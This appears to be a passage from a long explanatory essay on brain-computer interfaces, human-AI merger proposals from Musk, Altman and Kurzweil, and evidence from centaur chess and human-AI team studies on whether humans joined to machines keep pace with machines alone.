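Here r is a neuron's current firing rate, b is its resting rate, and w is the weight the software has learned for that neuron. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when the patient tries to move right and 10 times when she tries to move left. It gets a positive weight, so extra firing moves the cursor right. One neuron's signal is noisy, but combining 100 equally good neurons with independent noise cuts the error to a tenth of what it is with one.

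A team from BrainGate, an academic research programme, used the same principle for typing in 2026. Smithsonian Magazine explains that the two participants attempted 30 different finger movements, and the software matched each one to a key. A language model then corrected the text. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that the system could be calibrated with as few as 30 sentences, and that one participant reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 percent of words wrong. The other participant, who has the nerve disease ALS, typed more slowly, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

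Speech implants work similarly but decode attempted speech sounds. A Stanford team's implant let a woman with ALS communicate at 62 words per minute (Wu Tsai Neuro, *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute*). In the results published in 2023, the decoder got about a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. A year later, a team at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to get more than 97 percent of words right, though at about half the speed.

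### Why writing to the brain is harder

If a decoder misreads an intention, the user sees the cursor drift and corrects it. To send information into the brain, engineers have to know in advance which pattern of firing would produce the experience or idea they want. A stimulating electrode also activates whatever cells and fibres lie near its tip, often in a rhythm that doesn't occur in natural sight or thought.

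Cochlear implants, which more than a million people have received, show that a device can send useful information into the nervous system. They turn sound into electrical signals and deliver them to the hearing nerve through at most about two dozen electrodes. So few can be enough because the inner ear is laid out in order of pitch and because users learn over several months to hear speech in the crude signal.

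Restoring sight has proved harder. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) judged that retinal implants had failed completely, since every patient was still legally blind after decades of effort. That judgment is now outdated. In a trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025, surgeons put a chip 2 millimetres wide, with 378 light-powered pixels, under the retinas of people with a form of macular degeneration. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read noticeably smaller letters than before.

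Ears and eyes are the easiest places for a device to send information into, because cells in the ear are arranged by pitch and cells in the eye by position in the scene. Engineers have no such map for memories or abstract ideas, which a machine extension of the neocortex would have to exchange with the brain.

Skills would also be difficult to copy from one brain to another. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that a pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's own hands, muscles and way of correcting mistakes, so copying it into another brain would not produce another pianist. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge to the brain.

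### The human trials

The table shows where the main companies stood at the start of December 2026. Their devices differ more in where the electrodes are placed than in what patients use them for.

| Implant | People | Electrodes | Position | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | More than 30 | 1,024 | In the cortex | Cursor control, typing, speech |
| Synchron Stentrode, first version | 10 | 16 | In a blood vessel | Messages, browsing, shopping |
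| Neuracle NEO | 36 in trials by March | 8 | On the brain's outer covering | Control of a robotic glove |
| Paradromics Connexus | First long-term patient in June | 421 | In the cortex | Speech and text |

Neuralink announced on 25 November that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its first pivotal trial, the kind of large study that comes before an application to sell a device. The trial will enrol people with ALS, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). The company had 12 patients in September 2025 and 21 by late January 2026. Musk had promised "high-volume production" and fully automated surgery for 2026, as Newsmax's *Musk* (2025) reported, but since January the company has added closer to one patient a month.

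Neuralink's first human implant, in 2024, partly failed when its threads of electrodes slipped out of the brain. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 10 to 15 percent of the electrodes worked in that patient and 39 percent, or about 400, worked in the next. The French site Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* (2026) reports that after the company changed its methods, the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 patients.

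Neuralink measures cursor control in bits per second, based on how quickly and accurately a user selects targets. It says able-bodied people using a mouse score 8 to 10. One patient, Nick, passed 10 in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), and others have typed at up to 40 words per minute. But a mouse's score depends on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured about 5 to 6 bits per second for the mouse, and less than half a bit per second for an interface that needs no surgery.

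The company has also collected more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its patients. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* describes an experiment in which engineers kept 99 percent of one patient's decoding model unchanged and found that it worked better for a second patient than his existing decoder. Engineers may therefore not need to build a separate model for each brain, at least for moving a cursor.

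Synchron's implant is a mesh tube that doctors pass up through the jugular vein until it rests beside the motor cortex, which avoids opening the skull. Patients with the first version sent emails and operated an iPad. In November the company paused trials of a wireless second version, which has fewer electrodes, because the lead that carries signals from the implant performed poorly. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) says the company found no safety problem and made the decision itself.

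Paradromics will follow its first long-term patient, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, for six years. Paradromics (2026) announced that by September she was choosing her own words in real time and had spoken to her grandchildren on the phone. In October the FDA let the company recruit nationwide for its three trial sites, according to Paradromics. Before this first long-term implant, the company had reported more than 200 bits per second in benchmark tests, which measured how much information the hardware could carry, not how fast a patient could express herself.

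China was the first country to approve an invasive brain-computer interface, called NEO, for sale. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant* reports that all the trial patients who received NEO improved their grasp to some degree. The coin-sized device reads signals through the brain's outer covering and controls an air-powered glove. It has eight sensors and records less than the other devices. One patient, Dong Hui, could hold a pen and write his name again after nearly a year, according to Arora (2026), in *China approves NEO commercial brain implant before Elon Musk’s Neuralink*. He had also spent months in rehabilitation, so the implant may not account for all of his improvement. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reports that in July a patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive the commercial version.

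### Merge Labs

Most of these companies began with the aim of helping patients, but Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, began with the aim of combining human and artificial intelligence. Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) reports that the company came out of secrecy in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It plans to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to send signals by ultrasound, without putting an implant into brain tissue.

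One of Merge's founders, the Caltech researcher Mikhail Shapiro, is known for his work on gas-filled proteins that show up on ultrasound. If brain cells could make these proteins and change them when neurons fire, a device outside the tissue could read activity over a wide area. The molecules would still have to get into the right cells, probably by gene therapy, and healthy people might be as wary of that as of surgery. Ultrasound can reach deep tissue, but the skull weakens and distorts it. Merge says it is thinking "in decades rather than years", a slower timetable than Kurzweil's.

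Gestala, a Chinese company also working on ultrasound, raised 570 million yuan in its first six months and will begin with chronic pain, according to Qian (2026), in *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车”*. Across the field, PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion raised by 31 companies that make implants or related devices, including $1.24 billion by Neuralink.

### Ten bits per second

Better hardware may not be enough if the person using it is the slowest part of the system. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information per second. They count only differences that matter to the task, not details such as how hard a typist hits a key.

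An expert typist produces two words, or about ten characters, per second. English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit, and the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Finger speed doesn't seem to explain the limit, since typists slow down sharply when typing random letters. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, players study the cube and then solve it from memory. One champion took in the cube's arrangement, worth about 65 bits, in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits per second. The eye's light-sensing cells can send more than a billion bits per second.

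The typist's rule of five characters a word allows the implants to be compared on a common scale. At one bit a character, words per minute divided by 12 gives bits per second.

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink typing | 40 | 3.3 |
| Stanford speech implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for speech | 140 | 12 |
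| Clear spoken presentation | 160 | 13 |

If Neuralink reaches its goal, its patients will communicate about as fast as anyone else. That would greatly help people who can't speak, but healthy people would gain almost nothing. These rates are rough estimates, since another method that Zheng and Meister cite puts ordinary speech at 39 bits per second. But even a factor of four is tiny compared with the factor of millions that Kurzweil promises.

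Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for people to keep up with AI. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister call this belief "the Musk illusion". People have thoughts one at a time, but because any of about a thousand could come in the next second, it feels as if all of them were already there and only needed a faster way out. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

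Critics think the estimate leaves too much out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious activities such as walking could show much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics, puts the rate for posture at about 465 bits per second. This matters for controlling a robotic body, but it does little for the hope of faster thinking, which doesn't require sending balance signals to a data centre. Angle also accepts that perception and behaviour in cognitive tasks stay below about 50 bits per second.

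A stronger objection is that all these measurements come from behaviour. The brain might carry a richer stream of plans or meanings that never reaches the mouth or hands. Jiang agrees that nobody has measured such a stream, but doubts that reading it would help as much as it seems. An implant might pick up a word that the user considered and rejected, or an action she was about to cancel. She has to choose it before it counts as something she said, and choosing is slow. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, though he added that nobody knows why it exists.

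The estimate of 10 bits per second describes what passes between a person and the world, but a merger would be a link inside a mind. The two halves of a brain are already linked this way, by a bundle of about 200 million fibres. By Zheng and Meister's figures, a typical neuron in the cortex can send roughly 10 bits per second, so the bundle could carry up to 2 billion. At the same rate, Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes could carry about 10,000, or 200,000 times less. The bundle is a better model for Kurzweil's merger than the typist is, and it shows why a merger might need a fast link even if people always talk and type slowly. But the two halves of a brain develop together, and an adult brain would have to learn to use a machine it had not developed with. This problem led Vinge to propose experiments on embryos.

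Even a slow link between a brain and a computer can start a lot of work. In October, Neuralink's engineers let a patient start an AI agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink" and then a task, which the agent carried out on his computer, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. The system replaces a voice he has lost, but for a healthy user it would do roughly what speaking to a phone does now.

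### From a thousand neurons to 86 billion

On the generous assumption that each of Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes records one neuron, the implant records one in 84 million of the brain's 86 billion neurons. To record all of them by the start of 2045, about 18 years away, the number recorded would have to double a little over 26 times, or once every eight months.

The first BrainGate patient received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Neuralink's first patient received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once in animals had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

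| Neurons to record | Doublings needed | Doubling time to reach it by 2045 | Year reached at one doubling every six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 9.9 | 22 months | 2086 |
| 860 million (1 percent of the brain) | 19.7 | 11 months | 2145 |
| 16 billion (the neocortex and the rest of the cortex) | 23.9 | 9 months | 2170 |
| 86 billion (the whole brain) | 26.3 | 8 months | 2185 |

A merger may not require connecting every neuron, since neighbouring neurons often carry related signals and Kurzweil wants to connect only the upper levels of the neocortex. But connecting one percent of the brain instead of all of it reduces the number of doublings needed by fewer than seven, and even reaching a million neurons by 2045 would require about the pace of Moore's law. The pace of progress could change. In 2025 Neuralink announced a plan for 25,000 channels per implant by 2028. If the company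 achieved that and continued at the same pace for another 17 years, it would be close to the speed required. The table covers only reading signals from neurons, and Kurzweil's extension would also have to write signals to them.

### Robots in the bloodstream

Wires will probably never reach most neurons, because each wire damages tissue as it goes in. The nanobots Kurzweil proposes would avoid this by travelling through the capillaries, and he expects them to connect brains to the cloud in the 2030s. To record from every neuron in the cortex by the end of 2039, the number recorded would have to double every six and a half months.

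Researchers have tested small robots for delivering drugs in animals. In 2017, a team at the University of California, San Diego, used tiny magnesium-powered particles to deliver an antibiotic in the stomachs of mice, and later treated pneumonia in mice with swimming algae that carried drugs. In 2025, a team at ETH Zurich steered magnetic drug capsules through the blood vessels of pigs and the fluid around a sheep's brain. The largest of these capsules are almost 2 millimetres across, far too wide for capillaries, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. In people, doctors can already use magnets to steer a swallowed camera around the stomach, but the camera is the size of a large pill.

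The experiment closest to Kurzweil's picture came from Deblina Sarkar's laboratory at MIT, also in 2025. Her team attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected the cells into the veins of mice. The cells carried the devices out of the bloodstream to an inflamed spot in the brain. There, near-infrared light from outside powered the devices, which stimulated nearby neurons. This shows that electronics can reach the brain without surgery, which many people would have doubted in 2005. But the devices went where the inflammation was, and they did not read neurons or exchange messages.

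Heat may be the hardest obstacle. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Current implants use roughly a microwatt or more per electrode, and ten billion robots using one microwatt each would release 10,000 watts inside the skull. At a thousandth of that power, they would still give off 10 watts, half as much heat as the brain. Each robot would therefore have to sense, compute and transmit on well under a billionth of a watt, and would still need a power source.

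### Scanning a brain instead

Uploading needs a good enough record of the brain and a computer to run it, but no permanent link between brain and computer. Researchers start by slicing preserved tissue very thinly, photographing each slice with an electron microscope, and tracing the neurons from one image to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

In 2024 an international group called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, a map of about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple simulation in which each neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total was high enough. When the researchers switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to those that make the fly extend its mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions.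 That is impressive for a model built mostly from wiring, but the behaviors it covers are simple reflexes. It does not learn or contain memories of a particular fly's life.

The map of the mouse brain is much further from completion. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing 500 million connections and about 84,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Even for the roundworm *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons biologists mapped by 1986, they still cannot derive all the worm's behaviour from its wiring, partly because the map does not show how strong each connection is or how chemicals change the connections.

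In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google described a cubic millimetre of human cortex that had taken about eleven months to image and produced 1,400 terabytes of data. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million times larger, so at the same rate a single microscope would need about a million years and would produce 1.7 billion terabytes. A thousand microscopes, each a hundred times faster, could finish in about a decade. Most of the data would be unnecessary once software had traced the connections, since Zheng and Meister calculate that 50 terabytes would be enough to specify the strength of every synapse.

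Running the result may be the easier part. In a 2008 study, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain with simple firing neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, less than the Google system Kurzweil cites could perform in 2023. If the simulation had to include the electrical behaviour of each part of a neuron, they estimated 10²², or nearly 400 such systems. Nobody knows how much detail a simulation needs to reproduce a mind. The fly model can't settle the question, because a simplified model may reproduce a feeding reflex but not a personality.

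The brain in the scanner also has to be dead, so this route leads to the kind of copying that Olson and Weber think no one survives. It would leave no living brain to join to a machine.

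## Whether humans joined to machines keep pace with machines alone, 1998 to 2026

Some advocates of merging see it mainly as a defence. They expect machines to overtake people and think joining the machines is the best way to avoid being defeated or left behind.

### The competitive case for merging

In 2016 Elon Musk told a conference audience that he didn't love the idea of being a house cat to AI. ScienceAlert reports that he suggested adding an "AI layer" to the brain, which would work with the cortex as the cortex works with the limbic system, the deeper structures involved in emotion. In 2018 he described Neuralink's ultimate goal as a long-term symbiosis with AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). At a Neuralink presentation quoted by Verdict, he said that "even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind," but that with a fast enough connection "we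 can actually go along for the ride."

Sam Altman was more worried about conflict. His 2017 essay *The Merge* argued that superhuman AI will arrive unless we destroy ourselves first. He thought that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will fight, so everyone should want a single team whose members care about one another. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he saw was for humans to serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system.) Kurzweil rejects the idea of two sides because he expects AI to be an extension of us.

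Altman's argument supports giving humans and machines the same aims more than it supports physically joining them. Colleagues can share an aim without connecting their brains, and a person connected to a machine with different aims would have that conflict inside her own mind. One group's merger also would not stop another group from building a machine with no human part.

That last possibility is the main difficulty for Musk and Kurzweil too. If one company runs a powerful machine by itself and a competitor runs the same machine joined to a person, the competitor gains an advantage only if the person improves on what the machine would have done alone. Otherwise it is paying for a slower machine. So the competitive case assumes that the human part keeps adding something as machines improve.

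### Twenty years of chess teams

Chess players have tested this assumption for longer than almost anyone else. Vinge put computer-assisted chess into his 1984 novel *The Peace War*, and in his 1993 paper he proposed admitting human-computer teams to real tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all humans, and he wanted to know how a human could use a program to play even better than it did alone. He hoped the teams would help intelligence amplification as admitting computers to tournaments had helped AI.

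In 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue, the former world champion Garry Kasparov arranged the first match in which both players had a PC running chess software. He played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov recalled that the computers caught tactical blunders, which left the players free to concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. Kasparov attributed the draw to the machines cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove this, but if he was right, a computer can help a player while making part of his skill worthless.

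In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, teams of people and computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1685 should score about 1 percent against a grandmaster rated 2500. Kasparov attributed the win to the amateurs' skill at getting their programs to look deeply into the right positions, and concluded that a good way of working with a computer could matter more than being good at chess.

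There were eight of these tournaments by 2008. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a human-machine team consistently took first place, although programs were already stronger than any human. That may overstate the human contribution, since one winning entry was built around Hydra, a chess supercomputer.

Teams' lead over computers looks narrower when judged by the quality of their moves than by their results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, used a newer chess program in about 2013 to grade 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers alone. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often they chose the same move as the newer program. But their average error was slightly larger than the computers', though many of the computer games had allowed more thinking time.

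The advantage then disappeared. In a freestyle event in 2017, a program finished first and the best team with a human in it came third. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the human's job had often been to decide which program to trust when two disagreed. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero in a system that chooses among them itself, and it plays better than AlphaZero alone.

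Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use any program, shows how little humans can now add to a program's play. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards (2023) writes that he won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and that one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. As recently as 2017, Edwards could win by preparing a move that programs had overlooked. By August 2026, 54 percent of the games in the 34th final had finished, and all were draws, according to *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026).

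These draws don't prove that the players contribute nothing. Chess may be a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case even a better player, human or machine, couldn't win. Science and business have no such limit, so a small human contribution could matter there for longer.

### Why a weaker partner stops helping

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied how a team works by simulating one with Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, and Leela, which had taught itself. When the two disagreed, a third program chose the move. Counting a draw as half a win, Maia alone scored 40 percent against a common opponent and Leela 35 percent. The team scored 54 percent with a chooser that had learned from experience when to pick each partner's move. It reached 80 percent with an idealised chooser that could play out both moves against the actual opponent.

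The researchers then replaced Leela with increasingly strong versions. The realistic choosers soon stopped outperforming Leela alone, but the idealised one could still find cases where Maia's move was better. A weak partner can therefore still improve the play in principle, long after it has become too hard to tell when to follow its advice.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, separates two ways in which a team can succeed. With P for performance, H for the human and A for the machine:

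augmentation = P(H + A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H + A) − the larger of P(H) and P(A)

Augmentation means that the machine helps the human. The competitive case for merging requires synergy, in which the team outperforms both the human alone and the machine alone. According to the review, when the machine is much better than the human, human intervention can become an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve a decision and many to make it worse.

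If a machine gets 95 of every 100 decisions right, a person who can overrule it can correct at most 5 decisions and could spoil as many as 95. If she overrules it 10 times, she has to catch all 5 of its mistakes to break even.

### What the experiments found

Other tasks may not show the same pattern as chess. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples.

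On average, the human-machine combinations did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the human or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.23 means the average combination scored at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results.

The average combines two opposite results. When humans were the stronger partner, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when AI was stronger, adding a human made the result worse (g = −0.54). The same pattern appeared in a study that used one design for several tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. A human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues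 suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

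Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for and read the studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with humans alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, compared with the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Teams of humans and AI again did worse than the better partner working alone, this time in almost entirely new studies. This result is less certain than the teams' gain over humans alone, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI by itself. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, although the studies were too varied to show that this was the cause. All 420 papers were peer reviewed, which takes time, so many of the systems they tested are now out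 of date.

### Doctors and researchers

Recent medical trials fit this pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher on decisions about treating patients than doctors with only their usual references. But GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it. In the team's earlier trial on diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, doctors who had it 76 percent and doctors without it 74 percent.

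Patients had even more trouble using the machine's medical knowledge. In a trial published in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people written medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, partly because they left out details or overlooked correct suggestions. A faster connection to the brain might supply the details a patient forgot to mention, but it would not make the patient better at recognising a good answer.

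In a Swedish trial of breast screening led by Kristina Lång at Lund University, AI sorted scans by risk, then sent the riskiest to two radiologists and most of the others to one. The radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings, and in results published in 2026, no more cancers appeared between screenings than under the usual system. Combining human and machine work had a real benefit, but the trial doesn't show whether the combination does better than AI alone, because nobody tested the AI by itself.

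In AI research, people may already have lost their lead at choosing experiments. For *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended research problems to the model Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 human experts. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the comparison tested decisions about what to try and what to conclude. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. Models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months, so a model four months older would have roughly matched those humans.

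In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that people were still ahead of models at a related task, predicting which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Human researchers got an estimated 77 percent right and the best model 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. The scoring favours people, because a model that had better judgment than the researchers would lose marks for disagreeing with them. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well the experiments worked, so their result is better evidence about who chooses well. But somebody also has to decide which problems are worth solving, and human preferences are at least relevant to that.

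Much of the human contribution now seems to be of this kind. Google DeepMind's October 2026 figure for code changes that still needed a person was 88 percent. That includes any human involvement, from rewriting half a program to saying what it should do, so it doesn't measure how much people added, but it does mean the company could not yet do without them. Chess went through a similar stage, when knowing how to direct the programs mattered more than knowing how to play.

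### Merger or replacement

Advocates can object that merging with a machine is different from working alongside one. A doctor reading a chatbot's answer has to understand it and decide whether to believe it, whereas a merged person would think with the machine directly. This might prevent many of the failures in these experiments. But the person would still have to add something the machine lacked, and a closer connection doesn't guarantee that.

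She might also slow the machine down. Suppose every step of her reasoning would take a brain the same time, but only one in every thousand has to pass through neurons and the machine does the rest instantly. She then thinks at most 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary person. To think a million times as fast, she has to reduce the neurons' share to one step in a million. A competitor with no neurons doesn't have this limit, so trying to keep up with it would push her to use her brain less.

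Kurzweil accepts this implication, writing that the biological part of our thinking will become of "increasingly little consequence". That is hard to reconcile with the argument that merging would let humans keep pace with machines, because a part of little consequence can't be the reason the whole keeps pace. Musk's phrase about going along for the ride has the same problem, since it implies that the human part doesn't improve the machine's performance.

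Whether this outcome is a merger or a replacement depends on what the biological part still does. It could choose the goals while the machine did everything else. The human would then matter a great deal, as a company owner does when she leaves the work to her staff, but giving instructions does not require an implant. This role might also be temporary, as Licklider recognised. If the machine came to choose better goals too, a person who insisted on her own would again be at a disadvantage against a machine alone.

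The biological part could also keep its experiences and enjoy the results. The person would then have gained from joining the machine, even though her brain added nothing to its work. But if removing her neurons would leave every plan and discovery unchanged, machines have replaced people in doing the thinking. Kurzweil can still say that humans have kept pace because he counts the machines as human, but by that definition humans would keep pace even if nobody merged with a machine.

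Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that even the future Altman calls good would mean the extinction of our species. That claim goes too far if people add machines to healthy brains and keep having children, but the worry is fair if competition rewards those who give up their biological brains. The Nation (2026) reports that Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. A company's intentions cannot settle whether its tools will replace people, because a system that helps its users today may do the same job better without them a year later.

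### Otto's notebook

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merger was already a few years in, since phones told people what to do, social media feeds determined how they felt and search engines decided what they thought. He added that a merge could take the form of electrodes in the brain, or of everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. But influencing people isn't the same as merging with them, since a newspaper can change how its readers feel and vote without becoming part of their minds.

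The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a better argument in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They argued that if we would call a process thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries, where he writes everything he needs to know, and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

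Clark and Chalmers didn't think that every book on a shelf is part of its owner's mind. Otto's notebook meets four conditions: he uses it constantly, he can get at it easily, he trusts its contents without checking, and he wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it. They were unsure whether the fourth was necessary, since people can acquire beliefs without noticing.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that connecting a thing to a mind doesn't make it part of the mind, just as a pencil doesn't do arithmetic when a mathematician uses it. They also argued that thoughts have meaning by themselves, whereas the ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only because people have agreed how to read it. Human memory also shows patterns that notebooks lack, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list.

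The point about habits is the weakest of these, since someone whose brain stored lists perfectly would still have a memory. The point about connection is right, but Clark and Chalmers relied on the notebook's role in Otto's life, not just on his carrying it. The dispute about meaning is harder to settle, and it also applies to language models, whose words may or may not mean anything to them.

Clark applied his view to generative AI in a 2025 article, *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. He thinks people have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools, and he cites evidence that human players of the board game Go became more inventive after programs surpassed them. He also warns that people with access to a search engine tend to overestimate their own knowledge. He wants people to learn when to trust an AI system and when to check it.

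That advice makes it harder for a chatbot to meet the 1998 conditions. The table compares Otto's notebook with two chatbots, one that answers from its training and one that looks things up in notes its user has written.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | Chatbot answering from its training | Chatbot searching the user's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | For some users | For some users |
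| Easy access | Yes | While the service is running | While the service is running |
| Trust without checking | Yes | Possible but unwise | Reasonable if it quotes them exactly |
| Accepted by the user earlier | Yes | No | Yes |

The chatbot with notes is close to Otto's notebook with a better index. The ordinary chatbot is more like a well-informed friend, because it gives answers its user has never considered. Clark and Chalmers allowed that in an unusually close couple, one partner's beliefs might serve as the other's notebook. A few people may rely on a chatbot that much, but someone who checks its answers, as Clark recommends, is treating it as an adviser. An AI agent that works for hours on its own is even less like a memory.

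Even if the argument succeeds and some people's minds already include their phones, Otto's mind would likewise have included his paper notebook, which made him no better able to compete with a machine. The Go players Clark cites became more inventive, but the programs remained stronger. An extended mind of this kind is an example of augmentation, in which a person with a tool does better than the person alone. The argument that merging lets humans keep pace with machines requires synergy, in which the combination does better than either the person or the machine alone.

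Relying on a machine can also leave people with less to contribute. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find precancerous growths in the bowel. Before they had the AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28 percent of examinations. A few months after they got it, they found one in 22 percent of the examinations they did without it. The study didn't assign doctors at random, so something else may have changed too. Clark could say that part of the doctors' skill had moved into the machine, while Adams and Aizawa could say that the doctors had lost it.
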